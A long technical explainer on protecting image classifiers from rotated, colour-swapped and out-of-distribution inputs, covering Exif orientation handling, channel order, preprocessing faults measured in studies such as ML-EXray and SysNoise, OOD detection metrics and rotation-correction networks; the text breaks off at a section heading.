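# Protecting image classifiers from rotated, colour-altered and out-of-distribution inputs

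## What an image classifier receives and how an input can be wrong

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a breed of dog, a kind of food, or a healthy or diseased lung. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from many labelled pictures. A good network is usually right about new pictures that resemble the training set, but it is less reliable on others. If a photograph is on its side, has red and blue swapped, is a negative, or shows something that no class on the list covers, the classifier still returns an answer, often a confident one. Researchers call inputs like those used in training "in-distribution" and all others "out-of-distribution" (OOD), though they disagree about which differences should make an input OOD.

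Engineers can protect a classifier by checking the file, correcting the picture, training on altered pictures, or adding a detector that rejects some inputs. Which of these helps depends on where in the process the problem arose.

### From the file to the answer

Suppose someone uploads a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel phone photo of a dog to a service built on ResNet-50, a 2015 network design that is still a common reference model. Pillow's *Image Module*, part of the manual for a widely used Python imaging library, describes opening a file as a lazy operation, which means the library identifies the format but doesn't read the pixel data until a later step needs it. A program can therefore check the format and dimensions with very little computation. Pillow itself checks the number of pixels, because a small malicious file can unpack into enough data to crash a server. It issues a warning above a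 set limit and an error above twice that limit. Checks on the file and its pixels before the classifier runs are called input validation.

Decoding produces a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The picture may still be sideways, because many phones store the rows as the sensor delivers them and record how to turn the picture as a number from 1 to 8 in the Exif data, a block of camera information inside the file. Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageOps* includes a function, which the programmer must call explicitly, that reads this number and applies the matching flip or turn (3 means a half turn, 6 and 8 mean quarter turns in opposite directions). It then deletes the number so that no later program turns the picture again.

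PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, an older manual page for the neural-network library, specifies three channels, red, green and blue, so a greyscale scan must be converted. For the current ResNet-50 weights, PyTorch's *resnet50* page specifies resizing to 232 pixels and then taking a central crop of 224 by 224. The dog photograph shrinks to 309 by 232, and the crop keeps about 70% of that area, so it may cut off the head of a dog at the edge of the frame. The software then divides every value by 255 and normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean for the channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224, 0.225). A reddish pixel with the values (200, 60, 40) becomes roughly (1.31, −0.99, −1.11).

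These figures apply to only one set of weights. The previous weights for the same network require a resize to 256. PyTorch warns that there is no standard preprocessing procedure, and that using the wrong one may lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs.

The network now holds 150,528 numbers. Its layers condense them into 2,048 internal features, and a final layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities. For class k out of K classes,

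p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the class with the largest probability is the answer.

The classifier cannot output "none of these", because the probabilities add up to 1 for any picture and the software picks the largest. ResNet-50 has 1,000 labels, such as tench and goldfish, and will give one of them even to a picture of pure static. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, says that learned models in general have the drawback of always returning a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong.

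A classifier can also assign a high probability to an image that belongs to none of its classes, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A classifier for cats and dogs might give an aeroplane logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax converts to a 95% probability of cat. Logits of −4 and −7 would also give 95%, since lowering both logits by the same amount doesn't change the result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain this confidence. Training favours features that separate cats from dogs, so an aeroplane that happens to have one of the cat features can get a high probability of cat even though it looks like neither animal.

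### Turns, channel swaps and negatives

Rotating an image by 90° moves its pixel values without changing them. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) does this with a transpose followed by a vertical flip. If an image has the row a b c above the row d e f, the transpose writes the rows as columns, which gives a d, b e, c f from top to bottom. The flip then reverses the order of the rows, which gives c f, b e, a d. The researchers wanted a network to recognise rotations from the content of an image, and they chose multiples of 90° partly because these operations leave no easily detectable traces. The task usually has a definite answer because people mostly photograph things upright, but it has none for images that show only round objects.

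At any other angle, the points of the new grid fall between the old pixels, so software has to estimate their values by interpolation, for instance as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Rotation also leaves the corners of the canvas empty. PyTorch's rotation function therefore takes an interpolation method, a fill value for the empty area and an option to enlarge the canvas. Rotating a square picture by 45° without enlarging the canvas leaves about 17% of the canvas empty. Cropping out the empty corners keeps at most half of the picture, because the largest level rectangle that fits inside the tilted square has half the square's area.

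These by-products matter when testing a classifier on artificially rotated pictures. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026), which studies networks that estimate how far a picture has been rotated, crops the corners because a network could otherwise infer the angle from the black borders. JPEG compression leaves another clue. It works in small square blocks, and rotating a decoded picture also rotates the faint grid of block edges, which reveals the angle unless it is a multiple of 90 degrees. For its large training runs, the study therefore compresses each rotated picture again at a random quality and varies the interpolation method. A photograph from a tilted camera has no tilted grid, so a test without such precautions may partly measure the effects of the editing.

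Colour changes involve simpler arithmetic. Swapping red and blue turns the pixel (200, 60, 40) into (40, 60, 200), a strong blue. This typically happens when one program stores the channels in RGB order and the next reads them as BGR. The swap leaves greys unchanged because their three values are equal. A negative replaces each value v with 255 − v, so the original pixel becomes (55, 195, 215), a light greenish blue. Applying either operation twice restores the original image.

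Neither change is easy to detect from the size of the numbers. After normalisation the swapped pixel is (−1.43, −0.99, 1.68) and the negative one is (−1.18, 1.38, 1.94), both well inside the range of about −2.1 to 2.6 that any photograph can produce. If a programmer forgets to divide by 255, however, the network receives a red value of about 871, which a simple range check will detect. Converting to greyscale does not undo a swap, because Pillow weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. The original pixel gives a grey of 100 and the swapped one a grey of 70.

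### Misread files, unusual views and unknown objects

A classifier can receive a sideways image of a dog for two reasons. The program may have ignored a correct Exif orientation tag, in which case the file still contains the information needed to correct the rotation. Or the program may have read the file correctly, but the photographer held the camera at an odd angle, so a known object appears in an unusual form. The pixels can be identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to distinguish a software fault from an unusual photograph.

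Correcting an image's rotation or colour will not help if the object in it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier.

Researchers sort OOD inputs by what happens to the label. Under covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same, that is, P_test(x) ≠ P_train(x) but P_test(y | x) = P_train(y | x), where x is the image and y the label. For example, a picture of a dog keeps the label "dog" when it is turned upside down. Under semantic shift, the label is new, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives an aeroplane. Both shifts can happen at once. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) mentions pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, shown to a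 model trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection from which ResNet-50's 1,000 classes come. Both the subjects and the source of these pictures are new to the model.

The two shifts are less distinct than their formulas imply. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so rotation can change the label. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then be a familiar animal under the learned rule, even though cats were not a training class. The formal definitions also differ. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift with the distribution of images held fixed, whereas the survey by Yang and colleagues notes that new labels naturally change the distribution of images too. The survey's version is more realistic for photographs, because objects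 of different classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, usually look different.

### Repair, tolerate, refuse or ask a person

Repair usually belongs before the network, where software applies the Exif tag or restores the channel order. Tolerance has to come from the network itself, most often through augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). The aim is invariance, meaning that the network gives the same answer however the input has been transformed. Refusal can happen before, inside or after the model, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each option.

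A separate filter in front of the model works with any classifier, saves computation on the images it rejects, and makes the reason for each rejection clear. But it has no information about where the classifier tends to err, so it typically detects only unfamiliar inputs. A check after the model can use the model's output, so it can also reject familiar images that the model classifies with low confidence. How well this check works depends heavily on its confidence measure. Building rejection into the model allows the classifier and the rejection mechanism to be adjusted to each other during training, but requires detailed knowledge of the network and sometimes a new training algorithm.

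The most obvious built-in version is an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class worked well on bottles and cans, which resemble those examples, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An extra class works only to the extent that its examples cover the kinds of inputs the classifier will receive.

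A person can handle the pictures that the software refuses, which saves labour as long as refusals are few. Whether the software should refuse an unusual view of a known object depends on the use. In their survey, Yang and colleagues expect most classifiers to cope with such covariate shift, but they make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should answer only for inputs just like its training data. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks to give stable predictions under covariate shift, so a detector that relies on those predictions has less of a signal for refusing shifted inputs.

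### Two standards for a correct refusal

Researchers also judge detectors by two standards, which the ImageNet-OOD paper by Yang and colleagues separates. In new-class detection, a detector should flag pictures that show none of the trained classes, while in failure detection it should flag pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

If a classifier labels a picture of a dog turned on its side "dog", a detector must accept the picture under both new-class detection and failure detection, because the class is known and the label is correct. If the classifier labels it "seal", the detector must still accept it under new-class detection, because dog is a known class, but must reject it under failure detection, because the label is wrong.

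| Picture | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated dog | dog | accept | accept |
| Rotated dog | seal | accept | reject |
| Upright dog | seal | accept | reject |
| Aeroplane, not among the classes | seal | reject | reject |

In failure detection, which inputs the detector should reject depends on the classifier. If engineers retrain the classifier to recognise sideways dogs, the detector has to start accepting pictures that it previously had to reject. Failure detection suits a service whose users will act on the answers, while new-class detection suits a system that collects unfamiliar objects in order to learn them. Some rejections are wrong by either standard. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich and found that the classifier's answer stayed the same while the scores of two detectors fell substantially.

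### Thresholds, false rejections and AUROC

Such a detector computes an OOD score, a single number derived from the classifier's outputs or internal features, and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more normal picture. Four normal pictures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and three abnormal ones score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.60, the detector wrongly rejects one normal picture and accepts one abnormal picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 makes it accept all four normal pictures, but also two of the abnormal ones. Raising it to 0.85 makes it reject all three abnormal pictures, but also two of the normal ones.

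Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of normal pictures accepted against the share of abnormal pictures accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random normal picture scores higher than a random abnormal one. The example has 4 normal and 3 abnormal pictures, which make 12 such pairs. The normal scores 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than all three abnormal scores, 0.70 is higher than two and 0.40 is higher than one. That puts 9 of the 12 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for chance.

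An operator still has to pick one threshold. Researchers often set it so that 95% of normal pictures pass, then measure the share of abnormal pictures that also pass. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found that this share averaged more than 60% for detectors based on logits. When abnormal inputs are rare, most of the rejected pictures can be normal. If a service receives 10,000 pictures of which 100 are abnormal, a detector that passes 60% of abnormal pictures rejects 495 normal pictures and 40 abnormal ones. A reviewer would have to look through 535 pictures to find those 40, and the classifier would already have labelled the other 60.

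## Photographs misread by the software: Exif orientation, channel order and the ML-EXray study

The Exif orientation tag is a number from 1 to 8 that specifies how to turn or mirror the stored pixels. If a program ignores it, the classifier can receive a sideways picture from a valid file. Programs can misread colours just as easily, and neither mistake produces an error message.

### The eight orientation values

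The Exif orientation tag has one value for each of the eight positions a rectangular picture can take, which are the four quarter turns and their mirror images. A script on GitHub matches the values to Pillow's operations, and comments in a script on Hugging Face describe several of them.

| Value | What the software must do to the stored pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Mirror left to right |
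| 3 | Half turn |
| 4 | Mirror top to bottom |
| 5 | Mirror across the diagonal from top left to bottom right |
| 6 | Quarter turn clockwise |
| 7 | Mirror across the diagonal from top right to bottom left |
| 8 | Quarter turn anticlockwise |

Turning a camera never mirrors the scene, so ordinary photographs need only the Exif orientation values 1, 3, 6 and 8. Suppose a file stores the row a b c above the row d e f and has orientation value 6. A quarter turn clockwise gives the rows d a, e b and f c from top to bottom, so a picture three pixels wide and two high becomes two wide and three high. Values 5 to 8 all swap width and height. A program that calculates its crop from the stored dimensions and applies the orientation tag afterwards will crop the wrong shape.

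Programmers can also get the direction of rotation wrong. Pillow measures rotation anticlockwise, so the GitHub script uses a 270° rotation for value 6. A programmer who uses 90° instead gets an upside-down picture.

### What libraries do with the tag

Pillow leaves the pixels as they are until the programmer calls its orientation function, which has surprised users. In the GitHub discussion *TIFF orientation tag handled differently from most other software*, from the time of Pillow 6, someone whose scanned documents loaded differently in Pillow was advised to add that call. The Rust library documented in *image 0.25.9* on Docs.rs also applies the orientation as a separate step.

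OpenCV, another library that Python programmers often use to read images, rotates the picture by default, according to a copy of its notes in the documentation for WPILib, a robotics library. OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* lists two exceptions: a setting that only makes OpenCV ignore the orientation, and the "unchanged" mode, which returns the picture as it is in the file, including any transparency. A programmer who picks this mode to keep the transparency also loses the automatic rotation, perhaps without knowing it.

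MMCV, a support library for computer vision, has an image-loading function that can use any of four decoders. The function applies the Exif orientation tag by default with OpenCV or Pillow, but always ignores it with TurboJPEG or tifffile. An engineer who switches to TurboJPEG to save time will start sending sideways photographs to the classifier, even though the rest of the code is the same.

In a report reproduced by Good First Issue, a user of the machine-learning toolkit dlib said that OpenCV loaded a photograph as 2,592 rows by 1,944 columns, while dlib loaded the same file on its side, as 1,944 rows by 2,592 columns. A network trained on upright pictures loaded with OpenCV would therefore have to classify sideways ones if the program running it loaded them with dlib.

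Developers can easily miss this fault when they look at the uploads. Modern CSS's *image-orientation*, a reference page for web designers, gives "from-image" as the initial setting, so a browser applies the orientation tag unless the page's author overrides it. The developer sees an upright dog on the screen while the classifier receives a sideways one. To find the fault, the developer has to display the pixel array that the program passes to the network.

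### Missing, wrong and repeated turns

The orientation tag disappears when a program saves the pixels without copying the metadata. If a programmer opens a photograph in Pillow and saves it again without applying the tag or passing on the Exif data, the new file contains a sideways image and no record of how to turn it. OpenCV's standard write function also drops the tag. This does no harm after a normal read, which has already turned the image, but after a read in unchanged mode the orientation is lost. Services that strip metadata to protect users' privacy should therefore turn the image first.

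An orientation tag can also be wrong when the photo is taken. Phones use gravity to work out which way is up, but they can't do this reliably when someone holds them flat above a plate or a document. The tag may then reflect how the person held the phone a moment earlier, and a program that follows it will turn an upright picture on its side.

Anyone can also edit the Exif orientation tag. If a moderation system ignores the tag but browsers apply it, an uploader can store a forbidden picture sideways and set the tag to 6, so that people see it upright while the classifier receives it on its side. A forged tag gains the uploader little if the classifier and the viewer both apply it, because both then get the same picture. The remedy is to apply the tag once, on arrival, and use the resulting pixels for both the classifier and the public copy.

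If a program rotates a photograph's pixels but leaves the old orientation tag in the file, the next program that applies the tag will rotate the photograph again. Pillow's function deletes the tag to prevent this, but the deletion has apparently sometimes failed. In a bug report on GitHub, a user showed that the tag's value was still in the Exif data after rotation.

HEIF files, which many phones use in place of JPEG, are more likely to be rotated twice because they can record the rotation in two places. The format has its own header for rotation, but some programs also apply an Exif tag in the same file. According to the documentation of pillow_heif, an add-on that lets Pillow read these files, Apple's macOS stopped using the Exif tag to rotate HEIF pictures with version 14 in 2023, so the same file could appear in different orientations before and after a system update. When the add-on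 opens a HEIF file, it resets the Exif value to 1 so that later software won't rotate the picture again.

### Channel order, transparency and colour profiles

Channel order causes a similar problem, except that the pixel array has no tag to record the order. OpenCV 5 still returns the channels as blue, green and red by default, though the programmer can request RGB. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper on software for testing models, attributes this order to legacy reasons. Caffe and Caffe2, two older neural-network libraries, followed OpenCV, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use RGB.

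The channel order a network needs depends on how its particular weights were trained, so models with the same design name can need different orders. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a study of models running on phones, gives BGR as the order for a design called Inception, but the settings that Dakkak and colleagues list for Inception-v3 specify RGB. Reading functions with the same name can also return channels in different orders. According to its manual page, *Loads an image from a file*, a MATLAB version of OpenCV's function flips the channels to RGB by default, so someone who copies the customary swap from Python code into MATLAB will turn correct colours into wrong ones.

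Greyscale pictures have only one channel, so channel order does not affect them, but the conversion to greyscale can vary. OpenCV can convert a picture to greyscale while decoding the file, and according to the notes that WPILib reprints, the result may differ from a conversion made afterwards.

Some files have a fourth channel, alpha, which gives the opacity of each pixel. OpenCV's colour mode drops this channel, which exposes the stored colours of transparent pixels that viewers normally hide. Those colours can be arbitrary. For example, OpenCV's standard lossless setting for writing WebP files may alter or discard the colours of fully transparent pixels to save space. If the transparent pixels around a black drawing are stored as black, the classifier receives a solid black rectangle.

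To avoid this, a program can blend the picture with a fixed background before dropping the alpha channel. With a white background and an opacity α between 0 and 1, each colour value c becomes αc + (1 − α) × 255. A fully transparent pixel then turns white, whatever its stored colour, and the black drawing stays visible.

Files for printing may also have four channels, for cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK). A check that only counts channels would confuse these files with RGB plus alpha, so the program has to read the colour mode and convert CMYK to RGB. An RGB file may also include an ICC profile, which describes the exact colours that its numbers stand for. OpenCV has functions that return the profile and the Exif data with the pixels. If a program ignores the profile of a photograph with an unusually wide range of colours, the picture will typically look a little dull, a much milder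 change than swapping red and blue.

### Limits on file type and size

OpenCV identifies a file's type from its content and ignores the extension, so an attacker cannot choose a decoder by renaming a file, and a filter that checks only names offers little protection. A service should keep its own short list of allowed formats and check each file's content against it, because every additional format adds another decoder that a malicious file might exploit.

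The notes reprinted by WPILib also give a default limit of 2^30 pixels, about 1.07 billion. At three bytes per pixel, a picture just under the limit takes up 3.2 gigabytes, enough to exhaust the memory of many servers, particularly if several such pictures arrive at once. A 12-megapixel phone photograph takes up only 36 megabytes. A classifier that shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels doesn't need billion-pixel pictures, so its operator could lower the limit to, say, 50 megapixels, which would take up 150 megabytes.

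If OpenCV cannot read a file, it returns an empty result and the program carries on, so the programmer has to test for this before passing the result on. OpenCV also has functions to check whether it can decode a file and to count the images in it, since a TIFF file may hold many pages and an animation many frames. A service that classifies only the first frame of an animation will miss anything that appears later.

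### What each fault costs: the ML-EXray study

Engineers who ship products with on-device models told Qiu and colleagues that errors in channel order, resizing, numerical range and orientation were common and hard to detect. App developers have to reproduce the preprocessing from training in new code, often without documentation. When the new code differs from the original, the app still runs, and finding the fault can take weeks or months.

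To measure the effect of such faults, the researchers installed classification apps on Pixel 3 and Pixel 4 phones. The apps read pictures from a memory card instead of the camera, so that every model received the same ImageNet photographs. The models included several versions of MobileNet, a family of small networks for phones, as well as Inception, DenseNet and ResNet-50. Each model first ran with the preprocessing used in its training. The researchers then introduced one fault at a time and recorded the top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first answer is right.

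| Fault | Effect on top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different resizing method | Changes by 1–3 percentage points |
| Red and blue swapped | Falls by 7–19 points |
| Wrong numerical range | Falls by up to 20 points |
| Picture turned by 90° | Falls by 21–39 points |

The resizing fault replaced area averaging with bilinear sampling. Area averaging takes the mean of all the original pixels that merge into each new one, while bilinear sampling uses only the nearest few. When a photograph is shrunk a lot, bilinear sampling skips many pixels and can create false patterns in fine textures.

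In the example of a wrong range, the model expects values from −1 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 1. A pixel value v then has the same effect as v/2 + 127.5 would have with the correct range. The reddish pixel (200, 60, 40) acts like (227.5, 157.5, 147.5), a pale pink, and black acts like a medium grey. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a washed-out picture in which recognition still seems to work. A check for values outside the permitted range would miss the error, because 0 to 1 lies within −1 to 1. An engineer can find it by checking the lowest value over a batch of varied photographs, which will not be negative.

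The quarter turn lowered accuracy the most, even though, according to the researchers, most of the models had trained on pictures augmented with changes such as random rotations and flips. Every picture in this test was sideways, whereas in a real service the orientation fault affects only photographs whose tag calls for a turn. If these make up a tenth of the uploads and accuracy on them falls by 30 points, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points, about as much as after a change of resizing method. A channel swap affects every colour picture, so it could lower overall accuracy more. An operator who watches only the overall figure could miss the orientation fault, while people who usually hold their phones upright would repeatedly get wrong answers.

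### Finding the fault with a reference pipeline

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray, a tool that compares the app with a reference pipeline. The reference pipeline is a second program that prepares the same pictures correctly and runs the same model on a workstation. The researchers adapted each one from the model's original training code.

The tool first compares the accuracy of the two programs. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares their outputs at each layer by dividing the root-mean-square difference by the range of the layer's values. For example, a root-mean-square difference of 0.5 in a layer whose values run from −2 to 8 gives 5%. A large difference at the model's input indicates a fault in preprocessing, and a jump at a later layer indicates a fault in that layer's calculation.

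Short tests called assertions then identify the cause. The channel-order test compares the app's prepared picture with the reference picture. If they differ, it swaps red and blue in the app's picture and compares again. A match after the swap means the app had the channels in the wrong order. A programmer can test for orientation in the same way, by rotating the app's picture and comparing again.

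The comparison also exposed faults inside the models. To save memory and time, phone apps often use 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. The 8-bit version of MobileNet v2 scored 0%, and the difference between the two programs jumped at its second layer. The cause was an error in TensorFlow's optimised code for one type of layer. The same error affected MobileNet v3, which also had another in its averaging layers. Qiu and colleagues were the first to find these errors, which could not have been caught by checking the incoming picture.

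A preprocessing test takes 4 lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it. A test for the 8-bit faults takes 13 lines with it and 265 without. While the app runs, logging adds at most 3 milliseconds per picture and uses about 4 megabytes of memory. On the Pixel 4, the time per picture rose from 128.2 to 129.6 milliseconds on the main processor and from 16.7 to 19.1 on the graphics processor. Recording every layer takes from 14 to more than 100 seconds, depending on the model, and produces tens to hundreds of megabytes of data, which is acceptable for an occasional test but not for every upload.

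The method depends on a correct reference. If the same developer writes both programs and forgets the Exif tag in both, the two sideways pictures will match and the test will pass. The test also cannot detect that the app ignores tags if all the test photographs are already upright and have no orientation tag, however many the developer uses.

### Channel order and decoders in other measurements

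Dakkak and colleagues measured how much swapping the colour channels worsened classification across all of ImageNet's validation images. They ran the models on servers instead of phones and changed only the channel order.

| Model | Correct order | Wrong order | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.41% | 67.44% | 11.0 |
| MobileNet 1.0 | 73.27% | 59.22% | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 77.38% | 63.21% | 14.2 |
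| ResNet-50 v2 | 77.15% | 63.35% | 13.8 |
| VGG16 | 73.23% | 59.17% | 14.1 |
| VGG19 | 74.15% | 60.41% | 13.7 |

These losses fall within the range that Qiu and colleagues found on phones. Leaving out the central crop lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points, and using a different order of operations when converting bytes to decimals changed it by at most 0.02 points.

The models still recognised most pictures with red and blue swapped, presumably because shape and texture are enough to identify many classes. The fault is therefore hard to notice by trying the service on a few pictures. Out of ten, ResNet-50 v1 would typically get about eight right with the correct channel order and about six with the wrong one, a difference that often arises by chance. Comparing the preprocessed pixels of a single colourful picture with a reference reveals the swap immediately.

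Decoders cause smaller differences. A JPEG file stores each block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, which the decoder converts back into pixel values. Some libraries use a faster, less exact calculation for this step. Dakkak and colleagues found that Pillow and OpenCV also convert the colours slightly differently, with visible deviations along edges. note.nkmk.me's *Reading and saving image files with Python, OpenCV (imread, imwrite)* quotes a warning from OpenCV's developers that the result can vary with the version of the JPEG library, the processor and the compiler settings.

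*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on more than 20 models. The researchers trained each network with a decoder from Nvidia and tested it with others. ResNet-50 lost about 1 point on average. When the resizing method changed, it lost 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at worst, but a tiny network for microcontrollers lost up to 9.3. Larger networks of the same family generally lost less.

The study also converted pictures from RGB to YUV and back. YUV separates brightness from colour, and many video decoders use it. ResNet-50 lost less than 0.1 points. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches, lost between 0.5 and 1.2 points. But a new decoder often affected them less than it did the older networks, so results for one type of network don't necessarily carry over to another.

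*SysNoise* also tested ways to make networks tolerate these differences. Common forms of augmentation helped against some and made others worse. Changing the decoder lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 1 point, but by 4.8 points with a method that keeps adjusting the network while it is in use. Mixed training, which chooses a decoder at random for each training step, worked better. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow scored 76.4% on pictures decoded by Pillow and 75.3% on those decoded by FFmpeg, a video tool. After mixed training, it scored 76.5% and 76.4%. Using the same decoder in training and operation is simpler for a service with one program under its control, while mixed training makes more sense for a model that will run on many kinds of device.

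### Checks on every file and tests before each release

The program has to check the file type, the number of pixels and frames, the orientation tag, the colour mode, the alpha channel and the colour profile of every upload, because these differ between files. The checks take little time compared with running the network. Channel order, numerical range and resizing method depend on the program instead. If the code swaps red and blue in one JPEG photograph, it will do so in every other one that goes through the same code path, so testing a few known pictures before each release is enough to detect the error.

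A small test set can cover most of the faults in this section. To test orientation, an engineer can take an asymmetric picture, such as a large letter F, and save it in the eight Exif orientations, each with the matching tag. The program should produce the same upright F from all eight files. If it ignores the tag, only the file with the value 1 will come out right. Running the program on its own output will show whether it turns an image twice.

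A pure red patch shows whether the channels are in the right order, and black and white patches show whether the pixel values are in the right range. With the ResNet-50 preprocessing from PyTorch, black should become (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80) and white (2.25, 2.43, 2.64). The set should also contain a drawing on a transparent background, a CMYK file, a damaged file and one that exceeds the pixel limit.

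The comparison needs a tolerance because JPEG decoders don't agree exactly. A channel swap changes two of a pure red pixel's values by 255 each, whereas the differences between decoders are so faint that Dakkak and colleagues and the *SysNoise* researchers both had to amplify them to make them visible in print. A tolerance of a few levels, averaged over the picture, should therefore distinguish a channel swap from a difference between decoders. PNG files avoid the problem because their compression is lossless, but they don't test the JPEG decoder. Engineers should repeat the tests whenever they change a library, a decoder or the model's weights, even if their own code stays the same.

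All of these checks and tests can succeed while the classifier still receives a sideways picture of a dog. Someone may have laid an old print sideways on a scanner, which then wrote the orientation value 1, or a messaging app may have removed the tag before the picture arrived. The file is valid, and both the program and a reference pipeline read it correctly, so comparing their arrays shows no difference.

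Qiu and colleagues made their sideways pictures by rotating them directly, so the loss of 21 to 39 points applies whether a photograph's orientation tag is ignored or missing. If the tag is missing, software can only estimate the upright position from what the picture shows.

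## Turning an image upright before classification: Google's Vision API and FoCal

People can tell which way up a photograph belongs from clues such as roofs, horizons, faces and lettering. A neural network can learn to use such clues from photographs turned by known angles. A program can then turn a picture upright before passing it to the classifier, which needs no changes. This suits classifiers that users cannot retrain, such as those sold as online services.

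### The 2019 study of Google's Vision API

Google's Cloud Vision API takes a picture and returns labels, each with a confidence score. Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested it with 100 street photographs in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*. They rotated each photograph through a full circle in steps of 3° and compared the labels with those for the upright original. At small angles the API returned fewer labels with high confidence, and at large angles it missed most of them. One photograph's top label changed from "landmark" when upright to "architecture" after a 120° rotation, which is vaguer but not wrong.

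The researchers then put a ResNet-50 in front of the API. They started from ImageNet weights and trained the network for 50 more epochs (passes through the data) on 41,372 street pictures, rotated by random angles during training. The network has 360 output classes, one for each degree. To correct a picture, the program shrinks a copy, uses the network to predict the most probable angle, rotates the full-resolution picture back by that angle, trims the black border and sends the result to the API. The API then returned mostly the same labels as for the original.

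The network sometimes left a picture upside down, so the researchers ran every corrected picture through it again. After the first pass nearly all pictures are level, either upright or upside down, so the final error rate depends on how often the network fails on level pictures. If it fails on 10% of tilted pictures but 3% of level ones, the second pass cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%. If it fails equally often on both, the second pass fixes some pictures but spoils as many others. Apte and colleagues do not report separate figures for one and two passes.

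They measured success with a similarity index of their own. Each label of the original picture gets a weight in proportion to its confidence, and the weights add up to 100. A label that is missing from the test picture scores nothing, and one that returns with lower confidence loses part of its weight. In their example the original has eight labels, and "font" has a confidence of 78 out of a total of 497, which gives it a weight of 15.69. Its confidence in the test picture is 71, so it scores 15.69 × 71/78 = 14.28. Five of the eight labels return, and together they score 63.78, an error of 36.22%. (The printed formula adds the two confidences at this step, but the worked example divides them.)

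The index treats the API's labels for the upright picture as correct, so it gives full credit for a repeated mistake. It gives no credit for a synonym, as the researchers acknowledge, and does not penalise an extra wrong label. It therefore measures how stable the labels are, which is only loosely related to how accurate they are. The main results are graphs without an overall figure, and they cover only street scenes, where buildings and road surfaces give strong clues to the vertical, far more than a plate of food or a skin lesion would.

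### Black borders, JPEG grids and half turns

The rotated street pictures had black borders, which the program trimmed from the corrected pictures. The two sets therefore differed in both rotation and borders, and the borders may have caused part of the loss of labels.

The borders may also have made the angle easier to predict. The outline of a turned rectangle shows its angle, except that a rectangle looks the same after a half turn. A network that relied on the outline would therefore make the same 180° errors that Apte and colleagues saw. But networks given pictures without borders make such errors too, so the errors don't show whether the borders helped. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* tested the effect directly by training two networks on cropped pictures and again on pictures with black borders. With borders, the mean error of one network fell from 1.24° to 0.86°, while the other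 stayed at about 1.2°. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) avoids the clue by blacking out everything outside a central circle. The circle's outline looks the same at every angle, but the blacking out removes about a fifth of a square picture.

The rotated grid of JPEG blocks can matter much more than the border. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, one network's mean error rose from 2.84° on freshly rotated pictures to 24.45° when the same pictures were saved as JPEG once more. When the researcher added a false grid tilted 20° from the scene, the estimates of two such networks followed the grid in 97% of pictures but were still in the right quarter of the circle in about 90%. The networks were using the scene for the rough direction and the grid for the exact angle. Networks with one class per degree learned this shortcut far more than most of those that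 output the angle as continuous values. Apte and colleagues' network also has one class per degree, so it could have learned the same shortcut if its street pictures were JPEG files.

With 360 separate classes, ordinary training also penalises a 1° error as much as a 180° error. In the 2026 study, some networks trained this way failed to learn the task at all. Giving partial credit for neighbouring degrees fixed every failure, and one network's mean error fell from 35.94° to 0.81°.

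With the JPEG clue suppressed, the best design had a mean error of 3.76° on varied photographs from COCO, a large public collection, compared with 6.09° for the best earlier network. One of its trained versions came within 10° of the right angle in 97.3% of cases. It was off by about a quarter turn in 0.9% and by about a half turn in 0.6%, typically on close-ups and symmetric scenes, often with no clear top.

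### Orientation in Google's documentation

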